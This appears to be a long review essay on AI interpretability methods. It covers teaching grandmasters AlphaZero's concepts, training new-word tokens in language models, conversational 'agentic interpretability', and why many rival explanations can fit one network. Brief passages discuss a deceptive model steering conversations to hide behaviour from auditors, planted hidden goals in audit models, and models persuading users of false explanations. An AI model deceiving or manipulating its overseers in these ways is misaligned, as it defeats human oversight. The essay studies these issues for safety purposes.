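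Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. The standard error looks too small. Because scores change by whole positions, it would be about 0.32 even if the gains and losses were spread as evenly as possible. The average gain would still be more than twice that, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests. Scores changed for ten concepts. If each had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time. Nearly half of the total gain also came from one player. The researchers present the study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

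### What the players may have learned

If the improvement is real, the players may have learned the concepts that AlphaZero's directions represent, but they could also have learned something broader. In another of the published positions, most players would use a rook to press an attack on Black's exposed king, while AlphaZero withdraws its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This move belongs to a different concept from the bishop's detour, but a player could learn from both to look for a quieter move than the natural one. A player who followed that rule would agree with AlphaZero more often without having learned either concept.

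Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have primed the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves. They think players at this level are less susceptible to such priming because they look for these moves all the time. That is plausible, but the players had also just seen a dozen or more examples of what AlphaZero prefers when it disagrees with a strong human. Practice with this unusual exercise may also have helped. With only four positions per concept in each phase, the second set could have been easier by chance.

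The published study describes no control group of players, although the experiment with student networks included a control student that learned from random positions. A similar control for people would give some grandmasters AlphaZero's analysis of positions unrelated to the concepts, then test everyone on the same prototypes. The researchers could also have tested each player on concepts that only another player had studied. Improvement on those concepts would suggest that the players had learned something more general. If they improved only on the concepts they had studied, that would be much better evidence that they had learned what the directions represent.

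Schut and colleagues published the positions they used, so other researchers could run a similar study. Those researchers could not repeat the search for concepts, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. They also could not examine each player's answers, which Schut and colleagues withheld for privacy.

The study gives some evidence that people can learn from AlphaZero's choices in these positions. The best players in the world missed most of the moves at first, and after studying the solutions, some described the ideas as new and hard to spot. The study gives weaker evidence that each direction corresponds to one concept that AlphaZero uses. A direction can separate good lines from bad ones in many positions because it combines several causes of good play, and a player could learn from those positions without learning what AlphaZero's network uses to group them.

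### From chess to science

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because new ideas are easier to test in chess than in science or medicine. AlphaZero's results also give people a reason to trust it when it disagrees with them. Most scientific models have no comparable record of beating experts, so a disagreement may mean the model has found something new or that it is wrong.

Kim and colleagues met this problem when they tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a scale from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, the model relied on signs that doctors use. For grade 1, it also gave weight to aneurysms, which doctors associate with grade 2. The model often gave grade 2 to patients who should have had grade 1, which suggests that this was a mistake rather than an early sign of the disease that doctors had overlooked. The specialist who reviewed the results wanted the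 model to give less weight to aneurysms in mild cases.

Accurate predictions are not always a sign of new knowledge. A network that accurately predicted planetary orbits yielded absurd formulas for gravity, which Vafa and colleagues could recognise as wrong because they already knew Newton's law. If the law were unknown, scientists would have to test the formula on new observations, much as Schut and colleagues tested each concept on new positions.

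The teaching step may be easier to apply in science than the rest of the method. Researchers could test whether examples chosen using a direction help a second model, or a human specialist, with cases neither has seen. Finding the direction would be harder. Schut and colleagues think their approach could provide a framework for other systems, but they tried it only on AlphaZero, whose search supplies a preferred plan and several rejected ones for every position. A model that grades eye scans produces no rejected plans, so researchers would need another source of contrasting examples. They might also need words for what they found, and perhaps a new language shared with machines, as Been Kim has proposed. The chess study avoided that problem because grandmasters are used to learning from examples.

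## New words and conversation as routes to a shared language

Been Kim, who worked on the chess study, proposed a shared language in *Beyond interpretability*, the abstract of a 2022 keynote at the machine learning conference ICLR. She wanted it to help people learn from AI, and expected it to be imperfect but useful.

Kim pictures human concepts and machine concepts as two partly overlapping sets, *H* and *M*. Probing for a concept that people already have, such as king safety, explores the overlap. Outside it are concepts that only people or only machines have. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), her example in the keynote was AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game surprised expert players. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest that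 the move may reflect a general idea that people don't yet understand.

They expect even the overlap to contain near matches rather than shared concepts, so a model's notion of positive sentiment, for example, would differ from a person's. They assume this without trying to prove it. It is also hard to tell which set a concept belongs in. The neuron that responded to cats and cars looked alien for years until Cammarata described it as detecting a V shape, which is an ordinary human concept.

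### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that researchers should coin words for concepts that only humans or only machines have. A useful word is neither too precise nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and a full description of a network's computation is also too precise. The statement that AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position is true but too vague to help anyone control AlphaZero or decide when to trust it. New words can also be combined with old ones, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Calling a neuron that tracks sentiment "sentiment-M" would also help researchers remember that what it tracks may differ from what people mean by sentiment.

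One objection is that existing words are enough, since a long description can convey any idea. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this, but reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and don't combine well. That is a good reason to want new words, but a weaker claim than the one in their paper's title. Others expect human and machine concepts to converge as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues think superhuman systems will widen the gap instead, and point out that people still can't explain why one meaningless word in a prompt can completely change a model's answer.

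They also acknowledge that having a word for something is different from understanding it. People already use the name "Move 37", but no one has learned from it what the idea behind the move was.

### Adding a word to a frozen model

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. To add a word, researchers create a new token with its own embedding and put the token in ordinary sentences, such as "Give me a ~short answer". They then train only that embedding and leave the model's weights unchanged. In a model with 7 billion weights, this means adjusting 4,096 numbers. If nobody uses the new word, the model behaves exactly as before.

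Each training example has a prompt containing the word, an answer *y*⁺ that shows the concept and an answer *y*⁻ that doesn't. Let *r*(*y*) be the amount by which training has raised the logarithm of an answer's probability. The loss is then:

*L* = −log σ(β[*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)]) − log σ(β*r*(*y*⁺))

Here σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to *r*. With β at 0.2, the loss starts at 1.39 because both values of *r* are zero. If *r* rises to 5 for the good answer and falls to −5 for the bad one, the loss drops to 0.44. The second term keeps training from lowering the loss just by widening the gap between the two values. If *r* fell to −5 for the good answer and −15 for the bad one, the gap would still be 10, but the loss would be 1.44, higher than at the start.

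Hewitt and colleagues' first new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. Answers from Google's open model Gemma never met these limits when the request used "ensure", and met them much more often with the new word. Gemma presumably already had some representation of length, so the word may have worked mainly as a more effective instruction.

The second word was an instruction to vary the answers. To make the training data, the researchers showed a stronger model up to four of its earlier answers and asked for a different one. They tested the word by having Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance. The word made its guesses much more varied.

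Both words teach the model a human concept, while the third was meant to teach humans one of the model's concepts. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but when they asked for one that was extremely not good, it refused and wrote that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. On average, Gemma scored the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2.

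The refusal suggests that Gemma rates refusals poorly, but the researchers could already see this from the scores they had trained on, where refusals were often at the bottom. They also compared the new word with its own negation, and that comparison doesn't show that the new word captures anything the English word "good" misses.

### Asking the model to define the word

A model that can use a new word may also be able to define it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this with a small version of Gemma in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained one new word on single-sentence answers, then asked the model for ten synonyms. Its list included "lack", and its answer falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without".

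The researchers then asked Gemma ordinary questions followed by "Give me a lack answer", and the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning that it works on models but makes little sense to people. The claim about people rests on the researchers' intuition, and a person asked for a "lack answer" might also guess that something should be left out.

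They turned this into a general test called plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word in the prompt with the model's explanation of it and measures whether the behaviour stays the same. The score is how far the explanation moves the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples, as a share of the whole gap. For "lack", the model usually writes 42.9 sentences, the training examples have 1.2, and the explanation produces 15.8, so the score is (42.9 − 15.8)/(42.9 − 1.2), or about 65%.

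For longer explanations, they put twelve questions to Gemma, such as what kind of responses the word describes, and had Gemini condense its replies into one instruction. They did this for seven words:

| Concept | New word | Long explanation | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
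| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| **Average** | **92%** | **83%** | **39%** |

These results are better than one might expect from a model that had never seen a description of the words. A useless explanation would score near zero on this test, but an explanation can pass by producing the right behaviour for the wrong reason. The training examples for the word for wrong answers came from a model told to be factually wrong or otherwise incorrect. The explanation of that word was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters, cut answers short and make spelling mistakes. It scored 127%, probably because a random string is a wrong answer, but it would give readers a poor idea of the training examples.

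It is also unclear how much of each explanation comes from Gemma's understanding of the word. Most of the questions included the request "Give me a ~flattery answer" or its equivalent, so Gemma was often showing the behaviour while describing it. Gemini could have simply described the flattery it saw. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like".

A different problem with the synonyms is that they seem to be left over from the starting word rather than discoveries about how a machine thinks. The researchers started the embedding for wrong answers from the word "single", and Gemma gave "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini" as synonyms. The word that made Gemma say "like" also started from "single", and for that one it gave "solitary", "lone" and "isolated".

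The most ambitious word stood for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. People have no word for this. Gemma succeeded 28% of the time when given examples in the prompt and 67% of the time when given the new word. The new word also worked better when answers had to be short, full of numbers and probable all at once, but examples worked better for short answers alone. The researchers tested explanations only for the seven simpler words, whose meanings they already knew, although an explanation of this one could have taught them something.

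### Comparing new words with plain English

Later studies tested whether the new words do anything that ordinary wording can't. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two words on the open model Mistral 7B. The word for brevity closed 95.5% of the gap, and a plain English instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the new word closed 69.2% and the English instruction closed 85.7%. When a prompt used both new words, the child-friendly score dropped to 23.4%, which is discouraging because words in a language are supposed to combine. Hewitt and colleagues had more success combining words when they trained on a wider range of sentences.

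In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a word on definitions instead of examples. In 20 paragraphs defining "hallucinations", the term for a model's false but plausible statements, they replaced the term with a new token. Telling Llama 3.1 8B not to generate the new token reduced its false answers to 1,000 trivia questions from 28.7% to 21.9%. Its correct answers also fell, from 25.1% to 17.6%, because it declined to answer more often. Putting all the definitions in the prompt gave almost identical totals. The model had learned roughly what the definitions said, but this didn't help it recognise which of its answers were false.

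Most of these words work in one direction only, since Hewitt and colleagues prevented the model from writing them. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained a word that a model could also produce, and taught the model to recognise and compare examples of the concept. However, they wanted to keep users from using the word. They fine-tuned models on harmful advice labelled with it, then removed it so that users could not type it and bring the behaviour back. In one model, typing an English description of the behaviour led to misaligned answers 0.1% of the time after training with the new word, compared with 32% after training with an English label. At least after this kind of training, a new word can evidently become linked to behaviour that an English description rarely triggers, but that makes the word's meaning harder to share.

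### A model that teaches its user

People usually learn a new word by talking to someone who knows it. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that models should explain themselves through conversation too. In what they call agentic interpretability, a model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it over several turns. The model builds a picture of what the person knows and where they are confused, and uses it to choose what to explain next. The person meanwhile builds a picture of the model.

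This differs from the probes, interventions and attribution graphs described so far, which Kim and colleagues call inspective and which treat the model as a passive object. Adding a chat interface to such methods doesn't change that. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant that takes plain-language questions about a model, sends them to suitable analysis tools and explains the results, so the user talks with the assistant rather than with the model being studied.

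In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a version of AlphaZero that could talk might learn that a chess player understands sacrifices but struggles with quieter positions. It could give an unfamiliar idea a name, such as "super_chess_37", and set puzzles slightly beyond what the player could solve alone. The player could ask questions, which the grandmasters in the earlier study could not do. All the examples in the paper are hypothetical, and it reports no experiments.

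Kim and colleagues concede that the method gives up completeness for interaction. A conversation covers only what the two sides happen to discuss, so it may miss important behaviour, and a deceptive model could steer the discussion away from that behaviour. For high-stakes uses, such as auditing a model for hidden goals, they say inspection may be more suitable. They also see a chance to learn from models now, while most are still cooperative.

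They do suggest one way to use conversation when a model may be deceptive. Researchers would alter the model's activations while it talked, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during surgery, and ask it to explain what had changed. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with evidence the researchers could see. But honest models also give false accounts of their own processing, as Claude did of its arithmetic, so a contradiction wouldn't show that the model was trying to deceive.

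That problem affects cooperative models too. Kim and colleagues accept that models have little insight into why they behave as they do, and hope that a person's questions will help both sides work it out. For instance, the person could ask the model what it would do in a slightly different case. Anyone can then check its prediction by giving it that case.

Conversations are also hard to compare. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the explanation depends on the path the conversation took, which makes it difficult to reproduce the explanation or isolate causes. Kim and colleagues suggest ending with a written summary that others can criticise, but if the model writes the summary, it may repeat the model's mistakes.

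### Measuring mutual understanding

Kim and colleagues argue that a teacher with no picture of the student must either guess what to explain or explain everything. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how much a model's picture of its user would add to a clear explanation written for everyone. Researchers could test this by giving some people explanations tailored to them and others explanations tailored to someone else. If both groups learned equally well, the model's picture of the user would not be helping.

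Nobody can directly measure what the human or the model understands, so Kim and colleagues propose two indirect measures. One applies when the aim is to improve the model. Researchers can check whether the conversation led to a change that made the model behave better. The model's replies might indicate, for example, that it understands a body of code poorly and needs the documentation in its prompt. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the possible objection that this measures only improvement, which other methods might achieve without anyone understanding more.

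When the aim is to learn a concept from the model, researchers can test whether a person predicts the model's judgments better after hearing its explanation. For example, the model explains its preferences among answers, the person predicts its verdicts on new answers, and the researchers compare the predictions with the actual verdicts. If there is no verdict to check, as with a chess idea nobody can define, researchers can measure whether the person gets better at the task, for instance whether a chess player's rating rises.

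Prediction scores need to be compared with a baseline. Gemma gave most answers 4 out of 5, so a person who always guessed 4 would often be right without having learned anything about its preferences. Prediction scores also can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same output, a limitation they share with the training of the observer described earlier.

### Teaching and persuading

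A model that knows what confuses its user probably also knows what will convince them. A good teacher uses this knowledge to correct mistakes, but it could also make a false explanation easier to accept. This could happen even if the model intends no harm, because training may, as Shen warns, reward explanations for sounding credible.

Asking users whether they understood would not distinguish understanding from persuasion, so researchers need a test that a persuaded but mistaken person would fail. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an online experiment that used such tests to study whether reasoning written with the user in mind helps people check answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers recorded how often participants correctly judged whether an answer was right, and how often their feedback led the model to correct a wrong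 one.

Participants who have merely been persuaded can still score well on the first measure if most of the answers are right. If 70 out of 100 answers were correct, a participant who believed all of them would score 70% while missing all 30 errors, so the errors need a separate score. A participant who knew the subject well could also do well on both measures without understanding how the model had reached its answers.

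A more direct test would have the model teach some people a true account of its behaviour and others a false one. Researchers could use the planted test models from audits, where they know which account is true. If people found the false account just as convincing, and still believed it after questioning the model, their confidence would not be evidence that they understood the model.

The model's picture of the user can also cause problems outside the lesson. Kim and colleagues note that it may affect the model's behaviour in subtle and undesirable ways. They cite a 2024 dashboard for conversational AI, by Chen and colleagues, that lets users control what a model has inferred about them, such as their gender. A similar display in a teaching system would let users correct the model when it misjudged what they knew, and would give researchers a record of what the model had assumed about each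 user.

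## What the cases share in checking an explanation

In each of the nine cases, researchers produced an explanation that passed some test, such as a probe's accuracy, a successful edit or a grandmaster's score. Passing is weak evidence for an explanation if many others would also have passed. Researchers can count these alternatives in a network small enough to search exhaustively, but a large network has too many to count.

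### Forty-five thousand explanations of one logic gate

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained small networks to compute XOR, a logic gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), then output 1 if only the first is true. A full explanation of such a network states which gates it uses and which neurons implement them.

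An even simpler network shows how two explanations can both fit. It has two hidden neurons. The first adds the inputs. The second also adds them, then subtracts 0.5 and replaces any negative result with zero. The output is three times the first neuron minus four times the second.

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, in either order | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
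| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Neuron 1 computes OR if any value above zero counts as "on", and AND if only a value of 2 does. Neuron 2 can also be read either way. So neuron 1 could be OR and neuron 2 AND, or the reverse, and both readings give the right output for every input.

An intervention can distinguish between the two readings. If we run the network on 0 and 0 but copy in neuron 1's value from a run on 0 and 1, the output becomes 3, which counts as a 1. The first reading predicts this, because OR is now on and AND is off. The second reading predicts 0, because in that reading neuron 2 computes OR, and neuron 2 hasn't changed.

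Méloux and colleagues' example had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they searched it in two ways. First they ran every part of the network by itself and found 85 parts, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly. They then counted the consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as gates, and the average was 535.8:

85 × 535.8 = 45,543 explanations

The second search used interventions like the one above. It started from two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons whose values could be swapped between runs with exactly the effects the formula predicted. It found 159 matches, including some for each formula, so interventions didn't narrow the explanations to one. This total isn't directly comparable with the first search's, because the second search tried only two of the 56 suitable formulas the researchers had listed.

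The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging because a language model has to do many things with the same neurons. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might ease in large models, but say that someone would have to show why.

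When several explanations survive, this casts doubt on a claim to have found the one true mechanism, but not on a claim that all of them share. In all 45,543 explanations the network computes XOR, though they differ on how and where. Similarly, someone who asks whether Othello-GPT uses the board to choose its moves doesn't need to know exactly how it stores each square.

### When the translation does the work

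In larger networks, a variable may be spread across many neurons. Researchers therefore train a map that converts an activation into a new list of numbers, swap part of that list between two runs, and convert the result back into an activation. They score the map by how often the swap changes the output in the way a proposed algorithm predicts.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect one exists for almost any network and any algorithm that solve the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every input produces a different activation at each layer, and that each layer has some activation leading to each possible output. Roughly, a powerful enough map can then recover the input from the activation, run the algorithm, and produce an activation that makes the network give the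 algorithm's answer. The map is then carrying out the algorithm in place of the network, like the probe that memorised a table of capitals.

They also trained such maps on Pythia, a family of language models. The task was to complete sentences like "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names. A non-linear map matched this algorithm to models with random weights 100% of the time, although those models can't do the task. The largest model they tested began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but a complex map scored almost perfectly both before and after that point. A linear map's score rose roughly as the model's ability improved.

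Restricting the map to linear functions therefore makes a high score meaningful. But this assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts aren't stored that way. Linear maps may then miss something real, but allowing any map lets a researcher find almost any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these risks. They lean towards the linear map because it follows the model's performance more closely, but admit that they can't formally justify this. The Othello work suggests a partial remedy, trying different labels before a more powerful map, since the board representation seemed non-linear until it was labelled in terms of "mine" and "yours".

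### Switching on an unused path

Linear interventions can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so it always equals the input. Unit 1 isn't connected to the output, so only unit 3 carries the signal to it.

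Suppose the input is 1, so the units are (1, 0, 1), and a researcher wants the network to behave as if the input were 5, when the units would be (5, 0, 5). The researcher swaps only the part of the activation along a direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally:

1. The sum of units 1 and 2 is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so it has to rise by 4.
2. The swap divides this rise equally between the two units, which gives (3, 2, 1).
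3. The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The intervention works perfectly for any pair of inputs, but neither unit carries the signal when the network runs normally. Unit 1 determines how large the change is, and unit 2, which is normally dormant, passes the change on to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on the task with the two names. They trained one direction in the eighth layer's feed-forward network and another in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found that this feed-forward network contributes little to the task. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A score above 100% means that, on average, the swap made the model prefer the wrong name.

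| What the researchers swapped | Feed-forward network | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward network, most of the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, which later layers can't read, and swapping the entire activation slightly helped the model. In the residual stream, where they estimated the disconnected part from the attention components that copy the name, all three swaps had similar effects. They argue that the residual stream is generally safer because every update at a token must pass through it. The Othello edits and the swap of "spider" for "ant" changed the residual stream, so this objection is weaker against them.

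The objection is stronger against the edit that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, since ROME changes a feed-forward network. Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap-like intervention along a single direction can often approximate a ROME edit, and that this intervention loses almost all its effect without the disconnected part. This offers another explanation for why edits succeed in layers where tracing finds no sign of the fact. The edit may open a new path to "Rome" without changing anything the layer had stored.

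In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that such effects can still be meaningful. One of their arguments, as Méloux and colleagues summarise it, is that an explanation of this kind still lets people predict and control the model. That is a good defence if control is the aim, but it doesn't show what the network does when nobody intervenes. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses swapping an entire activation as the standard and agrees that the network does not itself produce the feed-forward direction's effect. It adds that even the residual stream direction has a larger effect than the full swap, so training a direction to change the output may exaggerate real effects.

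### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it made very many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

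The paper proposes running the whole method on many randomised copies of the network and calculating:

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If none of 100 copies matches the trained network, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. With only 20 copies, *p* could still be as low as 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test need not take much compute.

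The paper tried this on BERT, an older language model. Linear probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. BERT may still represent sentiment. A random network also gives each word its own activation, so a probe can presumably learn by itself that "awful" is a bad sign. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

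A third experiment looked for the locations of places in a Pythia model, and the evidence for a learned representation held up when the trained layers were compared with randomised ones. A probe could already predict latitude and longitude fairly well (an R² of about 0.45) from the numbers that stand for the place names before the first layer. Passing these numbers through randomised layers lowered the score to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The comparison separates what the layers contribute from what was already in the input. The right comparison depends on the question, and the paper also suggests randomising a single block of layers, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained copy of the model.

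### Checks that rule out rivals

Testing an explanation on new cases exposes some of these failures. Sutter and colleagues' map scored poorly on sentences with names absent from its training data. But Makelov and colleagues always tested their directions on new names, objects and sentence patterns, and the misleading one still worked. A dormant path can work as reliably on new sentences as on old ones. Testing a different kind of prediction is more informative. For example, when researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal board into a position no game can reach, the model produced the right moves for that position.

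Interventions on the original model are stronger evidence when they include comparisons that could show the explanation is wrong, such as swapping the entire activation. More than one kind of intervention is also needed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which two parts, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. Removing either part alone changes nothing, so each seems to explain the behaviour by itself. The two explanations are equally simple, so simplicity is no reason to prefer one. But switching A on when the input is off turns the output on, which an explanation that mentions only B can't predict. The same test on B rules out an explanation that mentions only A, so the explanation has to include both. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions will distinguish between competing explanations.

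Agreement between methods helps if the methods could have gone wrong in different ways. Makelov and colleagues trained their residual stream direction only on the model's answers, then calculated a second direction from what the attention components are sensitive to. The two directions had a similarity of 0.78, while random directions would typically have about 0.03. Two probes trained on the same labels would support each other much less, since any flaw in the labels would affect both.

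Baselines address a different objection, that a simpler method might have found the same thing. They include random networks, questioning the model, and reading its transcript. In AuditBench, agents that read activations often did worse than those that only questioned the model, even when the internal evidence was good.

### Complete accounts and useful tools

Researchers disagree about how far these checks should go because they disagree about what interpretability is for. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. It cites progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful, and argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is really happening. This argument is strongest for problems nobody has anticipated, because researchers can't design tests for them in advance.

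Nanda and colleagues set out the opposing view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. They want researchers to choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and to measure progress on proxy tasks, smaller tasks that stand in for those problems and give a clear result. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting and probing, and inventing new ones only when those fail. They welcome exploration driven by curiosity if it has a time limit and ends with a proxy task to check the findings. Their best argument is that researchers without such feedback can spend years on convincing explanations that turn out to be wrong or useless. The results on non-uniqueness support this argument, since someone who wants the complete account needs a way to recognise it among thousands that pass the same tests.

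A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that scores crowd out understanding, because only work that beats the baseline survives. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, which it considers a failure both as an explanation and as a practical tool. The criticism of its practical use is too harsh, because these autoencoders helped auditors find a hidden objective without seeing any training data.

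The podcast host Robert Wiblin described a more modest hope when introducing a July 2025 interview with Nanda. He said that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help if other techniques filled the gaps. That might be enough for monitoring, where a tool can be useful even if its explanation is wrong. A probe that flags harmful requests does its job whether it detects harm or something that usually accompanies it. So a tool's usefulness can't establish what a model knows. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which is sympathetic to the pragmatic side, argues that a benchmark of usefulness can still produce false discoveries if it lacks a random comparison and an estimate of uncertainty. It also argues that people can keep believing that each network has one true algorithm, but they need evidence that singles that algorithm out.

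### The nine cases compared

The cases differ in how much of the right answer researchers knew independently, which limits how many rival explanations they could exclude.

| Case | Ground truth | Most demanding kind of test | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board in Othello-GPT | Exact for every square | Editing the board and checking the moves, including on impossible boards | Separate rules choose many of the moves without the full board |
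| Facts in language models | Known for the facts, but not for where the model stores them | Editing weights, and ranking answers to new questions with a probe | The edit opens a new path, and the probe detects plausible answers |
| A direction for truth | Known only for statements people can check | Shifting activations, and probing models trained to give wrong answers | The direction tracks what an informed person would accept |
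| The cat and car neuron | None, since people judge what counts as one meaning | Checking the description against new pictures | An ingenious observer has found a theme in an arbitrary mixture |
| Claude's addition | Known for the sum, but not for the method | Replacing features in the original model and predicting its new answer | Steps that the graph leaves out also produce the answer |
| Descriptions of activations | Known for the input text, but rarely for the internal state | Editing a description and steering the model with the difference | The verbalizer makes its own inferences from the general topic |
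| Planted secrets | Known, because researchers planted them | Audits by people or agents who don't know the secret | Narrow training leaves traces that a natural secret would not |
| AlphaZero's concepts | Known for AlphaZero's moves, but not for its concepts | Grandmasters solving new positions | The players learned to look for less natural moves |
| New words | Known for the training examples, but not for what the word means to the model | Replacing the word with the model's explanation of it | The explanation produces the behaviour for a different reason |
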